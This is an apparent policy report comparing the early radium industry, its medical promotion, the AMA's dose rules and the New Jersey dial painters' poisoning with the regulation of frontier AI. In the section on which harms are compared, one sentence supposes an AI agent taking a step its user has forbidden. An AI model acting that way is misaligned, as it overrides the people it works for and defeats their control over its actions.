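# How the Early Radium Industry Was Regulated, and What That Predicts for Frontier AI

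## What radium was, who sold it, and what is being compared

Radium is a radioactive metal that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898. In the first third of the twentieth century, companies in Europe and the United States extracted it by the gram and sold it to treat cancer, as a tonic, as an ingredient in cosmetics and to make watch dials glow. Some of the people who swallowed it, at work or as medicine, fell ill years later and died. Between the mid-1920s and 1941, American doctors, courts, legislatures and federal agencies argued over who should pay for those injuries. In the same period, they took the tonics off the market and set the first limit on radioactive material in the human body.

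Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Like the early sellers of radium, its makers are selling something new to many kinds of buyer while much about its harms is still unknown, so the radium case may help predict how governments and courts will respond. How much it helps depends on how similar radium and frontier AI are.

### The element

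An atom of radium is unstable. It eventually decays into an atom of another element, giving off radiation. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but a large number of atoms decays at a fixed rate, which physicists express as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the atoms to decay. Radium-226, the common form, has a half-life of about 1,600 years. Only about 3 per cent of it decays over a lifetime of seventy years, so a person who carries radium cannot rely on decay to remove it.

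Much of radium's radiation consists of alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. According to ATSDR, the US federal agency for toxic substances, they travel only a short distance and cannot pass through skin. They do their harm inside the body, where no layer of dead skin shields the living cells and the particles deposit all their energy in the cells next to them. Radium also gives off beta and gamma rays, which go deeper and burned the fingers of chemists who handled glass tubes of it.

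Those cells are mostly in or near bone. Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, and the body handles the two similarly. About four fifths of the radium a person swallows soon leaves in the faeces. The rest enters the blood, and part of it settles in the mineral of bones and teeth, which release it very slowly. Haz-Map, a database of workplace hazards, lists an "effective half-life" of 44 years for radium-226, which accounts for both excretion and radioactive decay.

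Each decay also leaves behind another radioactive atom. Radium-226 turns into radon, a gas. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes a decay chain that yields four alpha particles in fairly quick succession and a fifth after a delay. People with radium in their bodies breathe out some of the radon, and investigators later used this to detect radium in living people. One New Jersey company's luminous paint also contained radium-228, then called mesothorium, which came from thorium ore. Radium-228 has a half-life of under six years and is, weight for weight, more than 250 times as radioactive as radium-226.

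The curie, a unit of radioactivity, is roughly the activity of one gram of radium. A microcurie is a millionth of that, or 37,000 decays a second. One microcurie of radium-226 weighs about one microgram, so writers on the subject use the two units interchangeably. The 1941 limit for radium in the body was a tenth of a microgram.

### The companies

The largest American radium producer was the Standard Chemical Company. Its founder, Joseph Flannery, was a Pittsburgh undertaker who, with his brother James, had moved into vanadium, a metal that strengthens steel. *Radium City* (Lubenau and Landa, 2019) traces his interest in radium to his sister's cancer. He toured Europe in 1910 looking for radium to treat her, came home without any, and founded the company in 1911 to make it. Commercial production started in January 1913.

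The raw material was carnotite, a yellow mineral containing uranium and vanadium, from the Paradox Valley in south-western Colorado. *The Radium Industry in the United States* (2022), a chapter of *Seduced by Radium*, puts the yield at one gram of radium from 500 to 600 tons of Colorado ore, compared with 5 or 6 tons of European ore. Each gram also took 500 tons of chemicals, the power from 1,000 tons of coal and 10,000 tons of purified water. This made radium expensive. Coursey gives a price of $100,000 a gram, when gold cost 66 cents a gram, and other quotations ran as high as $160,000. In 1921, when American women raised money to buy Marie Curie a gram, Standard Chemical bid $100,000 but charged $65,656.50, which Lubenau and Landa take to be the bare cost of production.

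Standard Chemical made 2.1 grams in 1913 and 9.6 grams in 1914, most of it for European buyers. The First World War then cut off that market, and output dropped to 1.7 grams in 1915. Demand recovered during the war because armies and navies wanted instruments that could be read in the dark. These were painted with a mixture of radium and zinc sulfide, which glows when alpha particles from the radium hit it. One milligram of radium was enough for 30 to 40 grams of zinc sulfide, so the paint was affordable even at $100,000 a gram for radium. In 1917 Standard Chemical set up a subsidiary, the Radium Dial Company, to make the paint and sell painted products. Lubenau and Landa report that 95 per cent of the parent company's radium went into luminous paint. After the war, watch and clock makers replaced the military as customers, and the industry Flannery had started for cancer patients depended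 largely on sales for dials.

Its main rival in that trade was the Radium Luminous Materials Corporation of Orange, New Jersey. Two New York physicians, Sabin von Sochocky and George Willis, had founded it in 1914 to make a paint von Sochocky had invented. At its wartime peak the company employed as many as 250 young women as dial painters, some of them only 15. They shaped their brushes to a fine point with their lips, a habit called lip-pointing, and swallowed a little paint each time. In 1921 the company reorganised, replaced von Sochocky as president with its treasurer, Arthur Roeder, and became the U.S. Radium Corporation. A third producer, the Radium Company of Colorado, worked from Denver.

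The industry produced very little radium. Coursey, drawing on Landa's research, gives American output in 1920 as 32.5 grams, a little more than an ounce, of which Standard Chemical made 18.5 grams.

Congress considered controlling the radium industry as early as 1914, when Franklin Lane, the Secretary of the Interior, backed a bill to reserve radium-bearing public land for the government. The argument was about supply. Surgeons and officials feared that exports and private profit would leave American hospitals without radium for cancer patients. One witness, the New York surgeon Robert Abbe, also warned of doctors who would buy radium "as a toy" without knowing how to use it. Flannery and the western mining interests opposed the bill, prospectors rushed to stake claims while committees considered it, and Congress passed nothing. Congress had no comparable proposal about safety before it,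 although researchers had published reports of radium burns since 1900.

Richer ore from the Belgian Congo ended American radium production. It contained 40 to 50 per cent uranium oxide, compared with about 2 per cent in the ore Standard Chemical used. The Belgian owners planned to sell radium at $70,000 a gram, roughly what it cost the Americans to make. Standard Chemical stopped producing radium in 1922 and became a distributor for the Belgians. *A brief history of the American radium industry* (Landa, 1993) describes an industry that rose and collapsed within three decades. Manufacturers continued to use radium in luminous paint until the 1960s.

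### Ten dates

Most of the dates below come from Coursey and from Lubenau and Landa. The settlement date comes from the New-York Historical Society's *Get Me a Radium Highball*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Marie and Pierre Curie discover radium. |
| 1901 | Pierre Curie burns his own arm with radium to test German reports of injury. |
| 1911 | Joseph Flannery founds Standard Chemical. |
| 1914 | Von Sochocky and Willis found the Radium Luminous Materials Corporation. The American Medical Association accepts radium solutions for internal use. |
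| 1917 | Military orders bring dial painting on a large scale. Standard Chemical sets up Radium Dial. |
| 1922 | Amelia Maggia, a New Jersey dial painter, dies. |
| 1925 | The pathologist Harrison Martland and two colleagues publish evidence that radium inside the body is killing dial painters. |
| 1928 | Five dial painters settle their lawsuit against U.S. Radium. |
| 1932 | The American Medical Association withdraws its acceptance of internal radium. |
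| 1941 | The US National Bureau of Standards publishes the first limit on radium in a worker's body. |

### Was radium a general-purpose technology?

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the sectors that use it. These three criteria go back to work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in the 1990s. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the dynamo in its subtitle to represent such technologies and contrasts them with the light bulb. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but the effect faded once the market was saturated. The paper's third type is the microscope, an invention that makes research more productive.

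The classification matters for regulation as well as growth. One agency usually regulates a product with a single use, but a technology used in medicine, manufacturing, farming and the home falls under several bodies of law, and some of its uses may not be covered by any.

Radium's sellers offered it to everybody. *Radium Part I*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists elixirs, kitchenware, pillows, razor blades, cigarette holders and condoms among the goods that manufacturers claimed to have laced with it. Standard Chemical offered farmers a fertiliser containing waste from its ore mill. Flannery told the Senate in 1914 that the radioactive sand had increased his corn by 250 per cent, and in 1915 the company announced shipments of 75,000 tons a year. Cyril Hopkins and Ward Sachs of the University of Illinois tested the fertiliser in the field. They concluded that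 natural variation might explain the gains its supporters reported, and that well-informed farmers would not waste their money on it. R. R. Ramsey, a physicist at Indiana University, pointed out that the fertiliser added very little radium compared with what the soil already held.

The list of radium uses that worked is much shorter: cancer treatment, luminous paint, radiography of metals, and neutron sources for research. These cross several sectors, but the whole country produced only an ounce of radium a year, so it could not spread through most of the economy. Radium therefore only partly meets the test of broad use.

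The analogy to frontier AI fails on improvement, because a gram of radium in 1941 gave off practically the same radiation as a gram in 1898, and no research could change that. Chemical extraction, measurement and the forceps for handling the tubes did get better. The price also fell, from about $120,000 a gram in 1914 to the $70,000 that the Belgians planned to charge in 1922, but the Belgian price reflected a richer mine far more than any advance in the product. When nuclear reactors began producing new radioactive isotopes after the Second World War, radium's medical and commercial uses shrank almost to nothing.

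Radium led to more further inventions than its use in fertiliser would suggest. Physicists learned to draw radon off a radium solution, using an apparatus they called a "radium cow", and doctors used the gas to treat tumours. The number of American radium therapy practitioners grew from three when Standard Chemical started to 3,600 by the middle of the century, and Lubenau and Landa argue that these doctors were then ready to take up reactor isotopes. Landa adds that the industry's geological and chemical knowledge became the basis of uranium production. Most of this happened in laboratories and hospitals, while the watch trade's glowing dials led to little else. In the terms of Baily and colleagues, radium was a "light bulb" for watchmakers (a one-time improvement) and somewhat of a "microscope" for physicists (a tool for further discovery), but not a "dynamo" (a technology that spreads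 through the economy and keeps prompting new inventions).

### Frontier AI by the same criteria

The economic evidence covers generative AI as a whole, including older and smaller models as well as those at the frontier. Surveys disagree about how many firms use AI. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares a Census Bureau finding that about 17 per cent of US firms used AI of any kind in March 2026 with a McKinsey figure of 88 per cent from November 2025. It attributes much of the gap to the large corporations that dominate McKinsey's sample. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13 per cent did so daily. Even by the lowest of these figures, AI is used far more widely than radium ever was.

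The two differ most in improvement. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and calculate that the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by 24 per cent a year for 17 years. Their examples of further inventions are coding assistants, robot control and agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. They call the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive", and one of their reservations is that firms may not reorganise enough to exploit it. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, similarly concludes that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria, though the evidence is still early.

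The comparison is between a fixed substance that its sellers promoted as good for everything and a changing technology that may really have that many uses. This difference affects what radium can predict about AI. The radium that Martland found in dial painters' bones in 1925 was the same material that had gone into the paint in 1917, so what he learned about it stayed true. But an AI developer may have withdrawn or altered a model before anyone finishes studying the injury it caused.

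### Which harms are being compared

This report compares radium with four kinds of AI harm, and some match better than others. Injury to users is the closest match. A person harmed by following a chatbot's medical advice is in roughly the same position as someone who drank a radium tonic, since both were customers who trusted the product.

The dial painters are an obvious parallel for workers harmed by AI, but AI can cause both injury on the job and loss of work. Injury includes distress among people paid to sort violent material for training data. As for loss of work, Baily and colleagues cite evidence that growth in demand for computer coders slowed noticeably after the release of ChatGPT. The radium comparison applies to injury, since the laws the dial painters relied on compensated workers for disease and did not cover jobs lost to new technology.

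Misuse means deliberately using a model to hurt others, for instance by breaking into a computer network. Radium offers little precedent here, because it mainly injured people who made it, handled it or took it as medicine. Radium also has no counterpart to models that act against instructions, as when an agent takes a step that its user has forbidden, because it does not receive instructions or pursue goals. Any prediction about these two kinds of harm has to come from the behaviour of the companies, courts and agencies involved, since the injuries have so little in common.

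## How medical approval and promotion built the market

Radium first gained its reputation as a medicine because its radiation kills cells. A doctor could destroy a tumour by placing a sealed tube of radium against or inside it. In February 1914 John Anderson, who directed the Public Health Service's Hygienic Laboratory, showed a Senate committee before-and-after photographs of four patients with tumours of the hand, lip, neck and forehead. All four had shrunk remarkably, according to Lubenau and Landa. A few weeks earlier, Standard Chemical's lawyer, James Gray, had described his own case to the House. Surgeons had operated repeatedly on a fast-growing cancer on his spine before radium halted it and allowed them to remove it. Seven years later he was well enough to show Marie Curie around the company's plant.

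Anderson also had photographs of a fifth man, probably Congressman Robert Bremner of New Jersey, who had a huge tumour around his left shoulder. On Christmas Day 1913 the Baltimore surgeon Howard Kelly had put 11 tubes containing about a gram of radium into the tumour for 12 hours, and two days later he applied them externally. Bremner died in February. Joseph Flannery, Standard Chemical's founder, told the Senate that the doctors had "probably killed" him with radium, then asked to soften the wording in the record. In March James Ewing, a pathologist at Cornell, said that the dose had been excessive and had hastened the death. By the spring of 1914 the head of the largest American radium company and a leading cancer specialist had both said publicly that too much radium could kill a patient.

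### From tumours to the whole body

Doctors also gave patients radium to swallow or injected it, usually hoping that a small amount would stimulate the body. They tried this for gout, arthritis, high blood pressure and diseases of the blood. Unlike a sealed tube, which destroys the tissue next to it and is then removed, radium in solution travels through the body, and some of it stays in the bones.

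Much of the argument for drinking radium came from mineral springs. *The National Radium Emanator (ca. 1923-1930)*, a museum page from Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), quotes a 1922 article by Francis Glazebrook, a physician whose company sold a machine for making radioactive water. Glazebrook wrote that nobody questioned the healing power of the famous springs, or that their radioactivity was largely responsible for it, and he concluded that radium's future lay in internal use. Neither premise had anything to do with shrinking tumours, and a doctor could have tested both by giving some patients ordinary water. Glazebrook seems to have been sincere, and so were others. Kelly experimented with internal radium, and Coursey reports that Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised U.S. Radium, swallowed some to see how quickly he would excrete it in his urine.

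Frederick Proescher, a pathologist who ran Standard Chemical's laboratory for experimental therapy, made the most confident claims. He reported that many patients benefited from internal radium, and called intravenous injections of up to one milligram "perfectly harmless". One milligram is 10,000 times the amount that the 1941 limit would allow in a worker's body, although patients excreted part of what they received. Some of the benefit Proescher saw may have been real. Harrison Martland and his colleagues argued in 1925 that radium in the bones could seem to stimulate or cure for a time before it exhausted the tissues that make blood. A doctor who followed patients for only a few months would have recorded the early improvement as a success.

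### A seller that ran its own research

Standard Chemical needed American patients. In 1913 American demand for radium was one-seventh of European demand. The company set up a sales subsidiary, the Radium Chemical Company, because this demand was so low, as Robison explains in *The Radium Chemical Company*. When the First World War cut off European sales, Flannery set up a pathology laboratory, clinical trials and a free radium clinic in Pittsburgh, all under the same management as sales.

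The results appeared in *Radium*, a journal first published in April 1913. Charles Viol, the company's research director, and William Cameron, its medical research director, edited it. The company gave away 10,000 copies to doctors. The journal combined the company's own studies with articles from elsewhere, and readers could find an advertisement for a radium solution in the same publication as the research supporting it.

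The sales literature was more direct. The Radium Chemical Company's pamphlet *Radium Emanation Therapeutics* (1915) covered radium drinking water and bath water and gave oral and intravenous doses. Its handbill *Internal Radiumtherapy Arthritis Deformans*, from about the same date, offered radium solutions for what doctors now call osteoarthritis and listed prices per microgram. Another handbill, *Internal Radiumtherapy Pernicious Anemia*, recommended injections for a blood disease and supported them with a case report. In 1921 *Radium* itself reported that a worker at the London Radium Institute had died of the same disease in 1916, and that the death was attributable to radiation.

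That report also shows that the journal published some warnings. In 1914 it summarised 12 cases of injury among people who worked with radioactive substances, and in 1916 it reprinted an article by Thomas Ordway, a Boston doctor, on damage to the fingers of hospital staff. Ordway warned that cancer might follow. But such articles were few, and they dealt with radiation reaching the body from outside, so they gave doctors no reason to doubt that radioactive drinking water was safe.

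Standard Chemical also helped organise the doctors it sold to. Twenty-one physicians and Viol were the charter members of the American Radium Society, founded in 1916, and Cameron chaired the committee that decided who qualified to join. By 1918 the society had 53 physician members. At its centenary meeting, the physician Martin Coleman said that, from Viol and Cameron's point of view, the society's purpose was to help the company sell radium.

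Other producers copied the method. The United States Radium Corporation (1922), the dial painters' employer, published a volume of abstracts for doctors with chapters on cancer, skin disease, the eye, the thyroid and blood disorders.

AI developers are in a similar position to Standard Chemical, since they test their own products and publish the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products run on, and found that only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. But outsiders can run their own tests on a model once it is on sale, whereas few doctors in 1914 could obtain radium, let alone a laboratory to study it in.

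### What the American Medical Association approved

In 1914 the federal government did not approve medicines before sale. The nearest thing to approval came from the American Medical Association (AMA), whose Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry reviewed products and listed the ones it accepted in *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. That year the Council accepted sealed radium for treating tumours. It also accepted radium solutions for drinking, bathing and injection under the skin, and radon for inhaling or drinking in water. In 1917 it added Standard Radioactive Earth, which was mostly silica with a little radium ore mixed in.

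Doctors could reasonably take the Council's acceptance of a product seriously, because the Council did turn products down. In early 1914 it refused the vanadium medicines of another Flannery company for lack of clinical evidence. It also pointed out that the company's general manager had called himself a doctor without a licence and promoted a fraudulent obesity cure. Lubenau and Landa present the acceptance of radium as a reward for Standard Chemical's research, which suggests that the Council relied heavily on evidence from the seller. Standard Chemical advertised the decision in *Radium*, and the AMA did not withdraw its acceptance until 1932.

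Medical acceptance made internal radium a respectable treatment, alongside its use on tumours. *The Radium Industry in the United States* quotes Flannery, describing the widening market in 1915, as saying that radium had succeeded against certain cancers and many harmless skin growths, and was lately "finding a considerable use in internal medicine".

### Newspapers, Marie Curie and the shops

The press was less careful about such distinctions. An undated newspaper feature, *Pennsylvania Concern Makes Radium for $180,000 per Gram*, told readers that eminent physicians had declared radium a cure for cancer. Standard Chemical supplied its own material, including short films of its mines and laboratories by the newsreel company Pathé.

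Marie Curie's American tour in May and June 1921 brought radium more attention than any advertisement. Her schedule had 30 stops in 46 days, and 3,500 members of a university women's association filled Carnegie Hall to honour her. President Harding presented her with a gram of Standard Chemical's radium at the White House. While she was in Pittsburgh, the manager of the company's ore plant gave a talk about radium on KDKA, the country's first commercial radio station. Curie was ill for much of the trip. At her last press conference, she said her work with radium, especially during the war, had damaged her health. She rarely admitted this, and the remark did little to reduce enthusiasm for radium.

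It is hard to say how many sales the tour produced. It cannot have started the trade in radioactive water, because the Radio-Rem, a set of bottles that infused drinking water with radon, had already gone on sale in 1914. But companies kept entering the market after the tour, and Glazebrook incorporated two of them in 1922.

The best-known device was the Revigator, a jar made of radium-bearing ore. Its owner filled it with water at night and drank from it the next day, and the instructions recommended an average of six or more glasses. ORAU's *Radioactive Quack Cures* puts sales at several hundred thousand and the 1929 price at $29.50. The fashion for radium also spread to cosmetics and groceries. NRC's *Radium Historical Items Catalog* lists face clay, greaseless cream, soap and bread, along with Radithor, a bottled tonic. These sellers could profit from radium's standing with doctors without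 submitting anything to the AMA.

### The other source of growth

Medicine explains only part of the industry's expansion. Two New York scientists made luminous radium paint in 1903, but it had few buyers until the First World War. Standard Chemical's radium output rose from 5 grams in 1916 to 7 grams in 1917 and 13.6 grams in 1918. The military wanted the paint because it glowed, and would have bought it regardless of what doctors thought of radium water.

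Paint came to use much more radium by weight than medicine did. But weight is a poor measure of how many people swallowed radium as medicine, because one gram contains a million one-microgram doses.

The two trades also affected each other. Lubenau and Landa write that nobody at Standard Chemical worried about radium inside the body, because Proescher had called it harmless and the AMA had accepted it for drinking. The company's subsidiary, Radium Dial, employed women to paint with it. Coursey thinks the dial painters were at a disadvantage because the scientists advising their employers believed in taking radium internally. A factory manager who had read *Radium* would have seen little reason to stop a worker from putting a brush in her mouth.

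### A minimum dose and no maximum

The first quality controls dealt with weak products. Many devices for making radon water produced very little radon. In August 1916 the AMA's Council announced that it would not accept any that yielded less than 2 microcuries in 24 hours, because specialists considered small amounts worthless. ORAU's *The Radio-Rem Emanator (ca. 1920)* gives the Council's decisions on the five Radio-Rem models and the manufacturer's prices.

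| Radio-Rem model | Price | Claimed yield per day (microcuries) | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $15 | 0.07 | Refused |
| No. 2 | $25 | 0.37 | Refused |
| No. 3 | $45 | 0.74 | Refused |
| No. 4 | $90 | 1.8 | Accepted |
| No. 5 | $150 | 3.7 | Accepted |

The Council approved No. 4 even though it fell slightly short of the required minimum, but the rule still pushed patients towards stronger products. Anyone who wanted an AMA-approved Radio-Rem had to pay at least $90 and drink more than twice as much radon as the strongest model the Council refused would have supplied.

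The rule allowed manufacturers to go far above the minimum. Glazebrook's National Radium Emanator, on sale by 1924, came in four strengths. The weakest put about 18 microcuries of radon into a litre of water each day, nine times the minimum, and the strongest was rated four times as high. The company said in its literature that the AMA had accepted the machine as "meeting their standard requirements as to dosage". A buyer could easily have read this as a statement about safety, but the AMA's only dosage requirement was a minimum.

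The Council had the Radio-Rem's water tested for dissolved radium, and the test found none. Without radium, the water was less dangerous than a radium solution, because half of any quantity of radon decays in under four days, while radium can stay in bone for decades. But the Council can hardly have meant the test to protect patients from swallowing radium, since it had already accepted radium solutions for drinking.

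The Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, also protected buyers by measuring radium. A doctor could not tell by looking how much radium a sealed tube held, so sellers sent theirs to the Bureau. Even a small error was expensive. At $100,000 a gram, a 5 per cent shortfall on one gram would have cost the buyer $5,000.

The Bureau's staff measured the radium in a customer's tube with an electroscope, an instrument containing a thin gold leaf that stands away from its support while it carries an electric charge. Radiation makes the air around the leaf conduct electricity, so the charge leaks away and the leaf falls, faster when there is more radium nearby. The staff timed the fall with the customer's tube at a fixed distance, then compared the result with that for a reference tube containing 15.44 milligrams of radium, certified by Marie Curie, Ernest Rutherford and Stefan Meyer.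 They had to wait until radon and the other decay products had built up inside a new tube, because most of the rays that the instrument detected came from those products.

In the year to June 1920 the Bureau made more than 1,400 of these measurements, on a total of 25.5 grams. The Bureau claimed to have checked all the radium sold for medical use in the United States, and Coursey accepts that claim. Elizabeth Hughes, who did some of the work, later testified that its purpose was to find out how much radium the companies were selling to doctors. A certificate recorded what was in the tube, and the doctor decided the dose. The Bureau began its work on safe limits later.

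Part of the reason for this order is practical. A laboratory can measure the strength of a radium tube as soon as the decay products have built up, and a customer who has paid for a gram and received less can complain immediately. The injuries from swallowed radium took years to appear, so nobody in 1916 could have calculated a safe maximum from them. But Bremner's death had shown that an overdose from sealed tubes could kill, and the AMA could have asked for caution about internal doses without knowing the exact limit.

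Precautions for people who handled radium developed earlier. When Ordway wrote about injuries to his hospital's staff, the hospital was already using forceps and shielding and rotating its staff. In July 1921 a British committee recommended lead-lined containers and a working day of no more than seven hours for people exposed to X-rays or radium. These measures protected staff from rays from outside the body but did not limit what a patient could drink. The committee's recommendations also came five years after the AMA's minimum. Radium therefore suggests that the first published standards for other new technologies will certify that a product works, and that safety standards will come later.

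### Capability tests and safety tests in AI

Wan and colleagues found that AI companies tended to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks. By 2025, most developers were therefore not following the radium pattern, in which they would have published capability benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) long before tests of the harm it could cause.

Several developers had gone further, saying that before release they needed safeguards to reduce the risk of their models helping to cause biological harm to an acceptable level. The AMA's minimum kept weak products off its list, whereas these companies were holding back a product because it might be too powerful. Governments had also begun to act, with the European Union's AI Act and a California law on transparency in frontier AI. This is strong evidence against the prediction about timing.

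Wan and colleagues report that companies often said little about their testing methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions may be recalling the answers, so its score may overstate its ability. In this respect, a doctor buying radium in 1920 was better served than a company choosing an AI model in 2025, because the doctor had an independent measurement against a common standard. AI developers started testing for safety sooner than the radium companies did, but they had no equivalent of the Bureau of Standards for tests of either safety or ability.

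The average disclosure score on the index also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. But companies also stopped publishing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

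Companies' scores vary widely around the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, describes a widening gap in risk assessment and information sharing. It places Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of a group that includes Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The radium prediction may fit some developers in the second group better than it fits the leaders.

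The radium comparison fits AI best after a model's release. Wan and colleagues found companies most opaque on subjects that include how people use the models and how that use affects them. A test before release can show whether a model will answer a dangerous question that day, but not whether months of use will injure someone. To find that kind of harm, somebody has to follow the users, as doctors in New Jersey eventually did with the dial painters.

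## How the dial painters' illness was recognised

The New Jersey doctors had a small population to follow. Sharpe estimates in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters* that about a thousand people worked at radium extraction and dial painting in the north of the state between 1917 and 1924, most of them in Orange. By 1925 radium had definitely killed five of them, but it had taken almost three years from the first death for anyone to prove that radium was the cause.

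### From the brush to the bone

In a 1928 interview, one New Jersey dial painter described her routine to Swen Kjaer of the US Department of Labor (reproduced in Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025, *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry*). She received her luminous powder in small glass tubes holding a gram or two. She mixed a little at a time with adhesive in a crucible, usually getting some on her hands, and painted the figures with a fine camel-hair brush. At first the painters had a glass of water for rinsing the brush before they pointed it in their mouths, but managers took the water away because they thought it wasted paint. In 1919 managers also handed out cloths for shaping the brushes, then withdrew them for the same reason, according to *Radium Dial Workers*, by Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues.

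The Orange plant specialised in cheap watches with paper dials, which needed a water-based paint made with gum arabic. Water separates the hairs of a brush, so painters had to keep reshaping the tip to a point, and the gum made the paint easier to swallow than to spit out. Painters used an oil varnish on metal and enamel dials, which held the hairs together and tasted bitter. They often applied the varnish with a glass rod or a metal pen.

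*The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease* (DeVille and Steiner, 1997) puts a painter's average output at 200 dials a day. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, assumed 250 dials a day and 14 licks per dial, or 3,500 licks a day. At half a milligram of paint per lick, the painter would swallow 1.75 grams a day. Hoffman estimated that a week's paint contained 15 to 125 micrograms of radioactive material.

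His range is wide, and the surviving evidence about the paint does not narrow it much. Sharpe cites later analyses that found 0.4 to 0.7 milligrams of radioactive material per 100 grams of zinc sulfide. If the daily 1.75 grams were all dry powder, they would contain 42 to 74 micrograms of radioactive material over a six-day week. Coursey's richer recipe, one milligram to 30 or 40 grams, would give about 260 to 350 micrograms.

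*Malignancy from Radium* (Loutit, 1970) cites an experiment in which elderly volunteers absorbed into their blood about a fifth of the radium in simulated luminous paint. At that rate, 3 to 25 micrograms of Hoffman's weekly dose would enter the blood. A chemist might have expected nearly all of the radium to pass straight through the body, because radium sulfate, the usual form in the paint, is about 200 times less soluble than barium sulfate, which doctors safely give patients to drink before a stomach X-ray. Loutit could not explain how the radium crossed the gut wall.

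The body then excretes most of what it has absorbed, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *Radium in Humans* gives a formula for this, based on patients at an Illinois hospital who had received measured injections. The fraction left after t days is 0.54 × t^(−0.52), or 54 per cent after one day, 2.5 per cent after a year and 1.1 per cent after five years. A painter who absorbed 10 micrograms a week for two years would still have about 11 micrograms in her body five years after she left. This figure is plausible, since the Public Health Service examined dial workers in 1929 and 1930 and found up to 11.3 micrograms in those who had started before 1927.

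Radium in the jaw killed the bone cells around it, and infection probably then spread from the gums into the dead bone. Treatments that normally cured such infections did not work. Dentists in Orange called the condition "jaw rot", and many refused to pull a dial painter's teeth for fear of starting it or making it worse.

Radium also damaged the bone marrow, where the body makes blood. Doctors diagnosed aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops producing cells. At autopsy, however, the pathologist Harrison Martland found the marrow of the thigh bone dark red and packed with immature cells. Loutit, who reread these descriptions some forty years later, thought some of the women may have had leukaemia.

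Bone cancer usually appeared later than anaemia and bone infection. Of the 16 deaths Sharpe counted among New Jersey radium workers up to the end of 1930, 12 were from anaemia or dead and infected bone and four were from bone cancer. In the next ten years, two workers died of bone infection and 12 of cancer, and half of those cancers had started in bone. Doctors in the 1920s therefore identified radium poisoning from its fastest effects, while its slower ones were still developing in women who felt well.

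### From Maggia's death to the exhumation

Amelia Maggia painted dials in Orange until her last illness and died on 12 September 1922. She was the first of seven dial painters to die by the end of 1924. Their death certificates list causes including syphilis, gum disease, blood poisoning, anaemia and phosphorus poisoning, and none mentions radium. Nobody performed an autopsy, because there was no sign of foul play and the state health department had passed the plant as safe.

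The department had inspected the plant because of a mistaken diagnosis. In October 1922 an Orange physician reported that a former dial painter had phosphorus necrosis, a rotting of the jaw familiar from match factories. New Jersey's compensation law covered phosphorus poisoning, so state and local officials looked for phosphorus at the plant. They found no phosphorus and therefore no violation. But Martin Szamatolski, a chemist who advised the state, wrote on 30 January 1923 that he believed radium had caused the damage. He had no medical evidence for this, and no official followed up his suggestion.

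In September 1924 Theodor Blum, a dentist, described a patient whose jaw infection was unlike any he had seen. He was unsure of the cause, but in a footnote to the published article he called it "radium jaw". Hoffman then put the cases together, which nobody had done with the death certificates. In May 1925 he told a meeting of the American Medical Association about five dead and twelve living patients, all with diseased jaws, and blamed licking the brushes. U.S. Radium's own Harvard investigators had given the company their report almost a year earlier.

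After Hoffman had shown a pattern, Martland, the county's medical examiner, found radium in the workers' bodies. On 5 June 1925 Edwin Leman, U.S. Radium's chief chemist, died of anaemia at 36, after 14 years of working with radium. Martland's autopsy found about 14 micrograms of radioactive material in his body, mostly mesothorium. Later that month Martland examined Sarah Maillefer, a dial painter whose blood had a quarter of the normal amount of haemoglobin. She died within days, and he burned samples of her bones to ash to measure their radioactivity more accurately. In October he described a new occupational disease, based on these two autopsies and on five living workers who were exhaling radioactive gas. Sabin von Sochocky, who had invented the paint, helped with the tests and discovered that his own breath was more radioactive than the workers'. He died of anaemia in 1928.

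Maggia's family agreed to an exhumation in October 1927, after two of her sisters had joined a lawsuit against the company. Chemists wrapped photographic film around her bones, and the bones left an image on it. They measured 48.4 micrograms of radium in her body, 484 times the limit the Bureau of Standards published in 1941. Radium-226 has a long half-life, so it had barely decayed during five years in the ground and was still clear evidence of a missed diagnosis.

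### How to find radium in a living person

Martland used two tests on living patients, both with an electroscope, the instrument with which the Bureau of Standards measured radium tubes. In one test, he placed it 46 centimetres above the patient's chest and timed how fast gamma rays from the body made its leaf fall. This distance was a compromise, because an electroscope very close to the body responds mainly to the nearest bones, while one further away receives too little radiation.

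The breath test detected the radon that people with radium in their bodies exhale. Elizabeth Hughes, who had measured radium at the Bureau of Standards, explained the procedure to a New Jersey court in 1928. The patient breathed for about five minutes through bottles of calcium chloride and sulphuric acid, which removed moisture, and through glass wool, which removed dust. A pump drew the breath into a chamber attached to an electroscope, whose leaf fell faster when radon was present. Moisture would also have made the leaf fall faster, so the breath had to be dry. Hughes tested healthy people for comparison. The leaf fell at least twice as fast as normal for each of the five former dial painters who were suing the company.

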